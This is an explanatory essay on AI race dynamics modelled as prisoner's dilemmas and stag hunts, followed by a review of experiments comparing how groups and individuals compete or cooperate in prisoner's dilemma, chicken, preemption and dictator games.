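# Do organizations and governments act like individuals in AI restraint dilemmas?

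## What a restraint dilemma is and why it matters who the player is

A restraint dilemma is a situation where each party may gain by going ahead, but all would be better off if all held back. Fishing fleets that share a stock face one, as do rival states that could each build a new weapon. In 2026, many people are concerned about the dilemma over artificial intelligence. AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, and the governments of the United States and China can each push towards systems that outperform people at nearly everything, or hold back until someone knows how to keep such systems under control. The first to build such a system may win a large commercial or military lead, but if it escapes control, everyone loses, including those who held back.

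In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked Washington to help plan a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026), published around the same time, reports that the people building AI increasingly expect to need a slower pace, but that no company can risk slowing down alone. This predicament is usually called a prisoner's dilemma, a term from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Using the term assumes something specific about what each side wants, and that assumption may be wrong.

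### Two games and four payoffs

Two players each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to hold back ("cooperate") or go ahead ("defect"). Each gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T, for temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff.

In a prisoner's dilemma the order is T > R > P > S. An essay that a philosophy teacher posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2026, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, illustrates it with two states that could build nuclear weapons. Building costs 1, and a state that builds alone can take 2 from its rival. If both build, they face each other in a standoff and have only the bill to show for it. One state's payoffs are then:

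| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 (R) | −2 (S) |
| Build | 1 (T) | −1 (P) |

Building is better in both columns, so a state that cares only about its own payoff builds no matter what it expects its rival to do. Both states end up with −1, when they could have had 0 if both had held back. A promise by the rival to hold back does not help, since it only makes building more attractive.

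Using the weapons is another matter. Suppose each state could still retaliate after being attacked, though a first strike would weaken the retaliation somewhat. The essay's figures for that case are:

| | Rival refrains | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain | 0 (R) | −5 (S) |
| Strike | −2 (T) | −4 (P) |

Here R > T > P > S, which makes the game a stag hunt, named after the story of hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit each on their own. A player does best to refrain if its rival refrains and to strike if its rival strikes. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, both refraining and both striking, in which neither side would gain by changing its choice alone. Both players prefer the one where both refrain, and only doubt about whether the other will refrain keeps them from it.

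Parties to an agreement in a prisoner's dilemma need a way to punish cheating, because each would cheat even if it were certain the other would comply. In a stag hunt, they need assurance that the other will comply, because a state that is confident enough of its rival's restraint has no reason to break the agreement.

### How the chance of catastrophe decides the game

Which of the two games is the AI race? The LessWrong essay derives the answer from three quantities. W is the value of being first to build a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, and keeping control of it. D is the payoff, a large negative number, if the winner loses control. The chance of that happening is p, often called "P(doom)". The value of losing the race to a rival who does keep control is set at −W, so that the winner gains what the loser gives up. The four payoffs follow:

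- R = 0, because nothing happens if neither side builds.
- T = (1−p)W − p|D|, because a side that builds alone either wins or brings on the catastrophe.
- S = −(1−p)W − p|D|, because a side that holds back alone either loses to its rival or shares in the catastrophe.
- P = −p|D|, because two racing sides have equal chances of winning and losing, which cancel out, and the catastrophe remains.

Two of the comparisons hold for any p between 0 and 1. Mutual restraint beats a mutual race (R > P), and if the rival is building, it is better to build too (P > S). Only the comparison of T with R can change. Going ahead alone beats mutual restraint if

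(1−p)W > p|D|,

which is the same as p < W/(W+|D|). Below that threshold the race is a prisoner's dilemma, and above it a stag hunt. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, so that |D| = 9W, the threshold is W/10W, or 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%.

Setting W at 10 and D at −90 shows the change. Holding back is the better choice when the probability that the rival will hold back is above the value in the last column, which is calculated from the same payoffs.

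| Chance of doom | T | R | P | S | Game | Confidence needed in the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 0 | −4.5 | −14 | Prisoner's dilemma | No level is enough |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | −9 | −18 | Threshold | 100% |
| 20% | −10 | 0 | −18 | −26 | Stag hunt | 44% |
| 50% | −40 | 0 | −45 | −50 | Stag hunt | 11% |

The essay is partly a response to the writer Hunter Ash, who had argued that deterrence cannot work for AI unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". In this model, that is true only for someone who thinks doom is no worse than winning is good. But the last column also weakens the essay's conclusion that an agreement is feasible for anyone above the threshold. Just past the threshold, mutual restraint is hardly easier to reach in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the chance of catastrophe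 at 10% or more. With |D| = 9W, a player who believes the chance is exactly 10% must be completely certain that the rival will show restraint, and one who believes it is 11% must still be about 90% certain.

The model rests on several assumptions, most of which its author states. It assumes that the two sides are equally likely to win, and that a side that holds back while the other builds has lost. It also assumes that the first superintelligence can stop or defeat any later one, so only the winner's control of its system matters. Changing the odds of winning, or how bad losing is, does not move the threshold, because neither enters the comparison of T with R. But at very low values of p, such changes can produce a third game, in which one or both sides would rather race than see everyone stop. If a loser's system could also cause a catastrophe, the case for restraint gets stronger, and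 over some range each side would hold back even if the other did not.

The result depends mostly on the ratio of |D| to W, which nobody can measure. The author calls a ratio of nine to one conservative. One reader commented on the essay that winning might be at least as good as doom is bad, since the winner could shape the whole future according to its own values.

### RAND's two-country model

The LessWrong model treats restraint as stopping, but a slower race is perhaps more likely. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, models that case. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all work of economic or military importance. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects risk. Exactly one of them will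 reach AGI first, whatever they choose. The first country gains A, and the second gains B, a smaller but still positive amount, by adopting what the first has built. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which stands for the harm from misuse, loss of control or war between great powers.

Two countries at the same pace have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x, which is less than one half. Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's expected reward by (0.5−x)(A−B) but imposes a loss of c. If that gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If c is larger, mutual caution also becomes an equilibrium, and the game is a stag hunt, which RAND calls a coordination game.

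If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 25%, a country gains 0.25 × 8 = 2 from accelerating alone, before the shared cost. With a shared cost of 1, a country gets 6 if both are cautious, 7 if it accelerates alone, 5 if both accelerate and 3 if only the other does. This ordering makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. With a shared cost of 3, the same outcomes are worth 6, 5, 3 and 1, so a country does better by being cautious if the other is cautious.

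In both models, a large enough catastrophe turns the one game into the other. The threshold doesn't depend on the loser's fate in the LessWrong model, but it does in RAND's, because one country comes second even when both are careful. A treaty that shared the benefits of AGI would raise B, shrink the gap A−B and weaken the temptation to accelerate, even if no one changed their mind about the danger. Reducing the accelerator's advantage, which means raising x, would also weaken that temptation.

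Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries perceive the same risks and rewards, and know that they do. That is a strong assumption to make about the US and Chinese governments. A government that privately thinks c is large gains little if it believes its rival thinks c is small.

### Trust, and a rival who is already racing

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which predates both models, argues that the race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt. It accepts the premises of those who want the United States to race: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and states are rational and care above all about survival. It reaches the opposite conclusion because racing carries three dangers. A rival that expected to be at the owner's mercy might attack the project before it was finished. A technology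 able to overwhelm every army would be as dangerous to its makers if they lost control of it. The few people in command of it could overturn their own country's constitution. A state that took these dangers seriously would prefer that nobody build superintelligence.

A state might still build the system. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its system if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so building is the safer choice for the United States, though not for humanity. A low enough estimate of the chance that China will build would change the decision, which is why Katzke and Futerman are interested in verification. They argue that inspection need not be perfect, because the better mutual restraint is compared with a mutual race, the less confidence each side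 needs. The last column of the table above supports this, provided both sides put the danger well above the threshold.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reached a much more pessimistic result by modeling a later stage, when two players are already racing and each decides when to deploy. If the leader's system goes wrong, both players suffer the same loss. That loss therefore cancels out when a player compares leading with following, and its size has no influence on when the player deploys. A worse catastrophe only widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", the range of conditions in which a player deploys even though it expects to lose by it. Players who trust their own precautions more than their rival's have a further reason to hurry, and this reason grows with the size of the disaster they fear.

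Tan attributes the difference from RAND's result to timing, because Abraham and colleagues describe a choice made before the race has begun. That seems right. In the LessWrong model, the loss from doom also cancels out of the comparison between P and S, and a player facing a racing rival always prefers to race. Fear of catastrophe can keep two players at mutual restraint, but it does nothing to restore that restraint once both are racing.

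This depends on the premise that a player who waits has no effect on the risk. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops that premise. In its model, a state that pauses can still win, and would do so safely, whereas a state that wins by racing runs a 15% risk of catastrophe. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty, the paper's formulas imply that both race if catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt. Above that, each would pause even if the other raced. When one state is well ahead, the model can also produce an outcome where the leader pauses out of fear and the laggard takes the opportunity to race.

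So the structure of the race is unsettled. It depends on how bad the players think a catastrophe would be, whether a player who pauses can still win, and whether the race has already started.

### When the game repeats

All of the results so far concern a single decision, but developers and governments decide repeatedly. Repetition can change what is rational even when each round is a prisoner's dilemma.

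Whether the players know when the game will end matters a great deal. Suppose they know there will be ten rounds. In the tenth, both defect because there are no later rounds to consider. Both can foresee this, so they have nothing to gain later by cooperating in the ninth round, and they defect then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this method backward induction, and they call the spread of defection from the last round to the first unravelling. In a game of this kind with a known number of rounds, perfectly rational players who know each other to be rational never cooperate.

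The argument can't start if the players don't know which round is the last. Suppose that after every round there is a fixed chance of another, and that each player follows grim trigger, which means cooperating until the other player defects once and then defecting forever. In the weapons-building table above, a player who defects gains 1 in that round (T instead of R) and loses 1 in every later round (P instead of R). If the chance of continuing is one half, the players can expect one more round on average, so the gain and loss are equal. If the chance is higher, cooperating is better than defecting. This is a simple instance of the folk theorem, which holds that players who value the future enough can sustain cooperation in an indefinitely repeated game. Constant defection also remains an equilibrium, so repetition makes cooperation possible but not certain, much as in a stag hunt.

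The arrival of AGI fits neither pattern well, because it would happen once and end the game. Abraham and colleagues therefore built a version in which AGI may arrive in any round and the countries earn interim returns from lesser AI until it does. If each country commits to one pace for the duration, mutual caution is stable when the net temptation to accelerate, (0.5−x)(A−B) − c, multiplied by the odds that AGI arrives in a given round, is smaller than the interim returns a country gives up by accelerating alone. In the numerical example with a shared cost of 1, the net temptation is 1. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, an interim sacrifice of just over 0.11 per round is enough to deter a country from accelerating. The sacrifice must exceed 1 at 50% and 9 at 90%, because the repeated game becomes more like a single decision the nearer AGI seems.

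The condition helps only if a country that accelerates alone earns less in the meantime than one that keeps to mutual caution, but a developer that releases better models sooner would normally expect to earn more. Grim-trigger threats relax this requirement. When AGI is unlikely in any one round, countries need only earn more under mutual caution than under mutual acceleration. But a threat works only if each side can detect that the other has sped up.

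Repeated play does not encourage cooperation in every model. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, began with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which the dominant outcome was mutual sabotage. Repeated play made the competition worse, as did the prospect of "wonder weapons" and of preemptive strikes. Cooperation became possible only when Root added existential risks that accumulate over time.

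### One player or many

Each of these models has two players, and each player has one set of payoffs and acts as a single decision-maker. Abraham and colleagues explicitly assume that countries set priorities and their companies follow. Roussel and colleagues list the same simplification among the limits of their work. Policy comes from many people who are in strategic games of their own inside the state, and an American administration that faces an election every four years may prefer a short-term success to the country's long-term interest.

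The payoffs also depend on who the player is. A reader commenting on the LessWrong essay pointed out that reaching superintelligence quickly might let an individual decision-maker live more or less indefinitely instead of dying of old age. The author doubted that government officials think this way but allowed that the heads of AI companies might. If they do, W is much larger for the chief executive than for the company or the country, and the threshold rises with it. The same race could then be a stag hunt for a state but a prisoner's dilemma for the person who decides on its behalf.

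Even if everyone inside the company or the ministry faces the same payoffs, the group may choose differently from how each member would choose alone. Most of the experimental evidence on these games comes from individuals, usually students, playing for small sums. Whether it applies to organisations depends on what happens when several people have to make a joint choice, and there are three rival claims about that.

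One possibility is that groups are more self-interested than individuals. A person who feels uneasy about exploiting a stranger may feel less uneasy when colleagues share the profit and the blame. If so, groups would defect more often than individuals in a prisoner's dilemma played once, and give less away when generosity costs money.

Another claim is that groups are more strategic, because several people are more likely than one to see what the game rewards. Both claims predict defection in a single prisoner's dilemma, so that experiment cannot be used to distinguish them. Repeated games are more informative. If groups are more strategic, they should stop cooperating earlier than individuals when they know which round is the last. When the end is uncertain and future payoffs matter enough, they should cooperate at least as much as individuals do, because cooperation then earns more.

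The third claim is that groups are more cooperative than individuals, because discussion lets cautious and fair-minded members try to restrain the rest. If this is true, groups should hold back more often even in a single round, where they gain nothing by doing so.

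## Psychology experiments: groups compete more than individuals

Social psychologists have compared groups with individuals in the prisoner's dilemma since the 1980s, and their results mostly support the claim that groups are more self-interested. Chester Insko, John Schopler and their colleagues ran many of the early experiments in the United States. They repeatedly found that groups facing groups defected (psychologists in this field say "competed") more than individuals facing individuals. The psychologist John Thibaut named this difference the discontinuity effect, because people who are friendly enough as individuals turn hostile when they meet as groups.

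### The standard experiment

In *Are Japanese Groups More Competitive than Japanese Individuals*, Takemura and Yuki tested 160 Hokkaido University students with a procedure that Insko, Schopler and colleagues had used in 1990. The students arrived one at a time, received numbered cards in place of names and drew slips to decide who sat where. In the group version, two rooms held three students each, and in the individual version each room held one. After a quiz on the rules and a practice round, the students played ten rounds for money. The experimenters had told them to expect more than ten, so nobody knew the tenth would be the last.

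Each round took about a minute. The players turned over a payoff table and had 20 seconds to think about it, during which group members could talk to each other. Then the two sides met for 15 seconds at a table outside the rooms. Individuals came themselves, and each group sent one member, who could be a different person each round. They could say anything, but nothing they said was binding. Back in their rooms, they had 20 seconds to write down a choice, and the three members of a group had to agree on theirs. The experimenter collected the choices, announced the results and handed out a new payoff table. The experimenter never used the words "cooperation", "competition" or "team".

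One of the tables looked like this, in yen per person:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent competes |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 123 (R) | 41 (S) |
| Compete | 164 (T) | 82 (P) |

The amounts changed a little from round to round but kept the same proportions. A group received three times these sums, so that each member earned as much as a lone player would. At the time, 123 yen was worth about a dollar.

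In the Japanese experiment, individuals competed in 26% of their choices and groups in 50%. In the American experiment of 1990, the figures were 5% and 51%. Takemura and Yuki list twelve American comparisons by Insko and his colleagues, in which individuals competed in about 15% of choices on average and groups in about 51%. The gap ranged from 19 to 47 percentage points. The Japanese gap was relatively small because Japanese individuals competed more than American ones. Japanese groups competed about as often as American groups, contrary to the expectation that a "collectivist" society would produce fiercer rivalry between groups.

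At the rates of competition that Takemura and Yuki observed, members of groups earned roughly 9% less per head than individuals did, because a player who competes always gains 41 yen and costs the opponent 82. The players also had good reason to keep cooperating, since a one-in-two chance of another round is enough for grim trigger to sustain cooperation, as in the weapons-building example. Groups that were simply better at working out what the game rewards should have earned more than they did. They also did not learn to do better, at least within ten rounds, since the rate of competition showed no significant trend.

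### Four conditions that enlarge the effect

*Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, 2003) pooled 130 comparisons between groups and individuals from 48 experiments. Groups were generally more competitive, but four features of the experiments each independently affected the size of the gap.

The gap between groups and individuals was smaller when experimenters had programmed the opponent to reciprocate than when they had programmed it to cooperate or let it choose freely. It was larger when the members of a group made one joint decision than when each decided alone. Free communication between the two sides also widened the gap, because talking increases cooperation more between individuals than between groups. The gap also grew with the conflict of interest, meaning the degree to which an outcome that is good for one side is bad for the other.

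In *When groups are more competitive than individuals*, Schopler, Insko and colleagues (2001) varied the payoffs to change the severity of the conflict of interest. As the conflict became more severe, groups competed more, but individuals did not. The increase was larger for groups of women than for groups of men.

### Fear and greed

Wildschut and colleagues based their four conditions on the theory that groups feel more fear and more greed than individuals. A player may compete out of fear that the opponent will exploit it, or out of greed, because it expects the opponent to cooperate and wants to take advantage. Both motives lead to the same choice in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, so researchers cannot tell from that choice which motive was behind it.

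One way around this is to add a safe option that protects players from exploitation without letting them exploit anyone. A player motivated only by fear should choose it. *Individual-Group Discontinuity* (Schopler et al., 1993) found that groups offered this option still competed significantly more than individuals, though the gap was smaller, so fear seems to explain only part of the effect.

*Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity as a function of trust and categorization* (Insko, Kirchner and colleagues, 2005) also used a game with three choices, and varied how trustworthy the opponent appeared. A trustworthy opponent made both groups and individuals more likely to cooperate, but had no significant effect on how often they competed. This is roughly what one would expect if trust moves people from the safe option to cooperation but doesn't change the choices of those who want to exploit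 the opponent. Another possible reason, the researchers suggest, is that competing against a trustworthy opponent seems unfair.

In their next experiment, both groups and individuals cooperated more when the two sides belonged to the same category, but groups also competed more. Insko and colleagues call this the paradox of expected cooperation, because a group that expects the other side to cooperate also has a chance to exploit it. The difference between groups and individuals of the same category was greater among guilt-prone people, so recruiting conscientious members would not obviously help.

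More recent evidence also points to greed. In *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition* (Wildschut and Insko, 2025), 398 British students played a single round without communicating. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, 69% of those who believed they belonged to a group competed, compared with 43% of those who played as individuals. Yet these group members did not expect worse of their opponent than the individuals did. Across the experiment, which also included games where one side had more power, group members reported more distrust and a stronger wish to earn more than the other side. This wish followed the pattern of competition most closely. The researchers acknowledge that they measured this motive but did not manipulate it, so they cannot be sure it caused the choices.

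In *Individual-Group Discontinuity from the Differing Perspectives of Campbell's Realistic Group Conflict Theory*, Insko, Schopler and colleagues (1992) designed a three-choice game to separate wanting to win from wanting more money. One competitive option earned the most for the player's own side. Another gave the largest lead over the opponent but required the player to give up some earnings. Groups chose both options more often than individuals did. In a further experiment, players began to give up earnings for a lead only after some experience of competition, partly because of the lost earnings and perhaps because the choice seemed too confrontational at first. Merely dividing people into two categories did not produce this kind of rivalry, which groups seem to acquire by playing against each other.

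None of this rules out fear. In *Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Insko, Schopler and colleagues (1994) counted statements of distrust and greed, and found more of both in discussions between groups than in discussions between individuals. But the evidence for greed is stronger, because groups still compete when they have a safe alternative and when they think no worse of their opponent.

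### Support from inside and anonymity towards outsiders

One explanation for why people act more greedily in groups is that other members encourage selfish choices. Schopler and colleagues tested this by planting trained role-players in groups. Some consistently suggested cooperating and others consistently suggested competing. After each round, the group learned what the other side had done. The results were consistent with the idea that group members support each other's immediate self-interest when the opponent is vulnerable.

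*Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism* (Wildschut, van Horen and Hart, 2015) describes a study by Morgan and Tindale of how disagreements inside a group end. Each member of a three-person group made a private choice before the discussion. If two members wanted to compete and one wanted to cooperate, the group competed in 91% of cases. If two wanted to cooperate and one wanted to compete, the group cooperated in only 48%. A lone member who wanted to compete was therefore far more likely to prevail than one who wanted to cooperate, which is evidence against the idea that discussion lets fair-minded members restrain the rest.

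Groups also give their members anonymity, because outsiders see only the joint decision, not who voted for it. Schopler, Insko and colleagues tested this in *The role of identifiability in the reduction of interindividual-intergroup discontinuity* (1995) by telling some group members that the other group would learn how each of them had voted. Those members competed less and cooperated more.

It might seem to follow that openness makes groups behave better, but this depends on who is watching. Wildschut, van Horen and Hart seated 236 women in separate cubicles, three on each side of a room. Each spoke by video with the woman opposite for a minute and then made her own choice, once. Some believed they were playing as individuals, and others that they belonged to a group of three that would share its earnings. The experimenters told half of them that they would afterwards meet the others on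 their own side to discuss what they had chosen. Competition rates were as follows:

| | Individuals | Group members |
|---|---|---|
| Choices stay private | 17% | 26% |
| Own side will discuss them | 14% | 50% |

Group members competed significantly more than individuals only when they expected to explain themselves to their own side. Whether or not they expected this, about half of the group members thought the others on their side wanted them to compete, but that belief predicted their behaviour only when they were answerable to those others. So group members are under pressure to favour their own group, and accountability to the group enforces it, whereas visibility to the other side works in the opposite direction. The statistical evidence for the accountability result is not overwhelming, since chance alone would produce a result this strong about 4% of the time if accountability made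 no difference to the gap between group members and individuals.

Wildschut and Insko also mention that groups may compete more because members can tell themselves they are being selfish for their colleagues' sake.

### What turns three people into a group

Sharing earnings, sitting together and talking may not be enough to make people compete as a group does. Insko, Hoyle and colleagues (1988), in *Individual-group discontinuity*, tested this by building up groups of three students in steps. In one condition, the three students on each side shared their earnings but sat in separate rooms and played separate opponents. In others, they sat together in silence, had to discuss their choices, or had to reach a consensus on them. In the last condition, each side played collectively against the other. Cooperation was lower only when the three had to reach consensus or play collectively.

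The researchers' conclusion that a psychologically real group requires a consensus rule now looks too strong. In the 2025 experiment, just being told that a majority vote would settle their supposed group's choice made students more competitive, even though they never met the other members. The women in the accountability experiment each made their own decision. A formal joint decision is perhaps one of several ways to make people feel that they are choosing for others who will hold them accountable for the choice.

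*Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Insko, Wildschut and Cohen, 2013) compared three things that can make a set of people look like a unit: common fate, physical closeness and similarity. Only common fate had a consistent effect. Sets of three competed more with each other when the members of each set shared a fate. The researchers then varied common fate on one side only and put the people on the other side in separate rooms. Both sides competed more when the first side shared a fate. Statistical analysis suggested that sharing a fate made people feel like a group, which made them greedier, and also made them look like a group to their opponents, which made the opponents more fearful.

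If so, acting as a group and facing a group should each increase competition. *Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity as a joint function of acting as a group* (2007) reports a test of this. Three people played against what they believed were three others. Depending on the condition, a majority vote bound both sides, only their own side, only the other side, or neither. Competition was lowest when neither side voted as a group and highest when both did. The two mixed conditions fell in between and did not differ significantly from each other.

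Group size seems to matter little, at least for groups of up to eight strangers. In *Individual-group discontinuity in group-individual interactions* (McGlynn, Harding and colleagues, 2009), 487 students played ten rounds in which an individual faced either another individual or a group of two to eight. Play was more cooperative between two individuals than between an individual and a group. The size of the group made no difference, so cooperation was already lower when the group had only two people. Individuals and groups distrusted each other even before play began.

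### Other games

Groups compete more than individuals in some games but not in others. *Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity in the domain of correspondent outcomes* (Wolf, Insko and colleagues, 2008) compared the prisoner's dilemma with three games in which the players' interests overlap more. In chicken, the worst result for both players is that neither gives way (T > R > S > P). In leader and battle of the sexes, the players do well by coordinating, but each prefers a different way of doing so. Groups competed more than individuals in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken. In the other two games, both groups and individuals took turns getting the better result.

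Wolf and colleagues then varied how much both sides lost in the game of chicken when both competed. When the loss was very large, groups no longer competed more than individuals. The researchers compare this with the doctrine of mutual assured destruction, under which neither of two nuclear powers attacks because both would be ruined. Groups still cared about their relative standing, but not enough to ruin their own earnings for it.

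*Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (Mifune, Hizen and colleagues, 2016) studies a game close to a stag hunt. Each person starts with 500 yen and has an attack button. Attacking costs the attacking side 100 yen per person and the other side 400 per person, and if both sides attack, only the faster attack counts. If each side is equally likely to be faster, the payoffs are 500 for mutual restraint, 400 for attacking alone, 250 on average for a mutual attack and 100 for being the only victim. Refraining therefore earns more on average if the opponent is more than 60% likely to refrain. Greed has no role, since nobody gains by attacking a peaceful opponent. In an earlier experiment with this game, only one of 26 players attacked an opponent who had no button.

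About 40% of individuals attacked other individuals, and groups of three attacked other groups at almost the same rate. If groups generally feared each other more than individuals do, they should have attacked more often in this game. However, groups of three facing a single person attacked about twice as often. The individuals they faced were no more aggressive than individuals facing each other, so these groups were defending themselves against a mostly imaginary threat. Mifune and colleagues suggest that the groups attacked because they had more to lose in total, or because they wrongly assumed that a lone opponent would panic.

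The discontinuity effect is best established in games where one side can profit at the other's expense, and it does not reflect a general taste for aggression. When losses are uncertain, groups can even cooperate more than individuals.

### Students, small sums and short games

Almost all the players in these experiments were undergraduates. The effect has appeared among American, Dutch, British and Japanese students, and people who kept diaries of their daily lives also recorded more competitive encounters between groups than between individuals. Diary studies can't control for the cause of a dispute, however. The experimental groups were also unlike organizations and governments, because three students who met half an hour ago have no history, reputation or chain of command.

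The stakes were low too. A student at Hokkaido would have earned about nine dollars over ten rounds if everyone in the session had always cooperated. Schopler, Insko and colleagues (1991) varied the size of the payoffs and the players' relative power, and groups competed more than individuals by 35 percentage points in one comparison and 20 in another. This doesn't show how groups would act when a loss could ruin them, and the result from the game of chicken suggests that large enough losses would restrain them.

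Insko and colleagues (1994) found that the gap in competitiveness between groups and individuals was just as large when three groups played each other as when two did, so the effect isn't limited to games with one opponent. Groups were also more competitive in two games where each member chose how far to support the group against a rival. In the 2001 study, groups and individuals made and traded folded-paper figures instead of choosing from a payoff table, and the gap was about as large as in the usual game.

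Small samples are a more serious problem. Only one of the 48 experiments in the 2003 review had more participants than Wildschut and Insko's experiment, which had 398. In that experiment, 74% of group members competed, compared with 63% of individuals, when the games with unequal power are included. This 11-point gap is much smaller than the average of 36 points in the American comparisons. Some difference is to be expected, because the American experiments used real groups whose members talked to each other and to their opponents. Still, the direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

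Ten rounds is also a short game, and how the opponent behaves over those rounds makes a considerable difference.

### Opponents who reciprocate

In *Long-term outcome maximization and the reduction of interindividual-intergroup discontinuity*, Insko, Schopler and colleagues (1998) had confederates play by fixed rules. Some followed tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other side's last move. Others followed Pavlov, repeating a choice that turned out well and switching after a bad result. The gap between groups and individuals was smaller against tit-for-tat than against Pavlov or in ordinary play without confederates.

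The standard payoffs show why the two rules might have different effects. A group that cooperates throughout with either rule earns 123 yen per round. If it competes in every round against tit-for-tat, it gets 164 yen once and then 82 in each later round. Against Pavlov, it alternates between 164 and 82, because Pavlov returns to cooperation after each round of mutual competition. That averages 123, the same as cooperating.

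Insko and colleagues also found a smaller gap when the two sides moved one after the other instead of at the same time. Groups whose members scored higher on a questionnaire about concern for future consequences competed less. In a later experiment, Insko, Schopler and colleagues (2001, *Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity reduction through the anticipation of future interaction*) led some players to expect another meeting with the same opponent, which reduced competition between groups but not between individuals. It worked only for groups whose members were inclined to abstract thinking and trusted their opponents, so expecting to meet again doesn't help a group that ignores the future meeting or expects it to go badly.

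Lodewijkx, Rabbie and Visser (2006), in *Better to be safe than to be sorry*, drew a different conclusion from much the same evidence and their own studies in Utrecht. They argue that groups are more rational and calculating than individuals. Groups weigh long-term gains against expected retaliation, so they respond more strongly to the opponent's behaviour and the rules of the game. In this view, groups reciprocate cautiously, and the discontinuity effect disappears when the situation rewards cooperation clearly enough.

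The idea that groups are more calculating than individuals fits the finding that groups cooperated more when they expected to meet again. It also fits the finding that groups playing chicken no longer competed more than individuals did once mutual competition became ruinous. It fits the standard experiment less well, because groups there competed half the time and earned less as a result. Against tit-for-tat, a more calculating player should cooperate at least as much as a less calculating one, but in the 1998 experiment groups still competed more than individuals, though the gap narrowed. Groups have cooperated more than individuals in longer repeated games, where they have more time to learn that cooperation earns more.

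## Economics experiments: are groups more selfish or better at strategy?

A single prisoner's dilemma cannot show whether groups defect because they are selfish or because they reason better. Economists did little to compare groups with individuals until the late 1990s, but they used a wider range of games, some of which can separate the two explanations.

Economic theory had given them little reason to look earlier. As Kugler, Kausel and Kocher (2012), in *Are Groups more Rational than Individuals?*, point out, players who calculate flawlessly and care only about their own payoff should choose alike whether they are individuals or groups, at least in a game with a single solution. Real individuals depart from this ideal in two ways: they make mistakes, and they share money that they could keep. Groups could come closer to it by making fewer mistakes, by sharing less, or both. What each possibility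 predicts depends on the game:

| Game | If groups care less about others, they should | If groups reason better, they should |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator | Give less | Give the same |
| Guessing | Do no better | Come closer to the winning number |
| Ultimatum, first player | Offer less | Offer no more than acceptance requires |
| Trust, second player | Return less | Return the same |
| Centipede | Stop earlier | Stop earlier, if they expect opponents to do so |

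### The dictator game: generosity without strategy

In the dictator game, one player receives some money and decides how much of it to give to another. The recipient has no say, so the gift reflects only what the giver prefers.

Luhan, Kocher and Sutter (2006), in *Group Polarization in the Team Dictator Game reconsidered*, ran this game with 180 students in Innsbruck, half of them dictators. Each dictator first divided 5 euros alone. The researchers then put the dictators into thirty groups of three, each with a less generous, a middling and a more generous member. Each group had ten minutes of anonymous computer chat to agree on a gift to three recipients, with 5 euros at stake per member. Finally, the dictators decided alone again.

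People gave away an average of 19% of the money when deciding alone, 11% in groups, and 13% when alone again. Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so practice may explain some of the drop. But the chats suggest that the discussion also mattered. In 22 of the 30 groups, someone argued for keeping more for "ourselves". Fairness came up in 17 groups, but in 11 of those someone used it to argue for giving less, for example because the recipients would have done the same. In the longest discussion, a student who had given away half the money when alone pressed the others to give nothing. The three settled on 1 euro, and that student gave nothing in the last stage.

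Only the least generous member's earlier gift predicted what the group gave, but the three members' earlier gifts together explained just 8% of the variation between groups.

The best-known contrary result comes from Cason and Mui (1997), *A Laboratory Study of Group Polarisation in the Team Dictator Game*. Individuals gave 26.1% and groups of two gave 27.6%. Within groups, the more generous partner tended to prevail. The difference between individuals and groups was not significant, as Charness and Sutter note in *Suggested further reading*, an annotated list that accompanies their 2012 review, although other researchers have often cited the result as a case of groups being more generous. So the experiment shows that groups are not always more selfish, but it is hardly evidence that they can be more generous.

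Luhan and colleagues think the setting explains the disagreement. Cason and Mui called each pair to the front of the room and sent them into the hallway to talk, whereas the Innsbruck students never learned who their partners were. The setting also seemed to matter in a wage experiment that Martin Kocher and Matthias Sutter published in 2007. In this "gift-exchange" game, an employer offers a wage and a worker then chooses how much costly effort to make. According to Charness and Sutter, employer groups that used computer chat offered lower wages than individuals, but groups that talked face to face did not. Face-to-face groups of workers made more effort than individuals.

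This seems to conflict with the accountability experiment described earlier, in which women competed more when they expected to explain themselves to their own side. Perhaps people who have to face their colleagues do more of what those colleagues seem to expect, which may be loyalty against a rival in one game and decency towards a stranger in another. If that guess is right, groups have no fixed level of selfishness.

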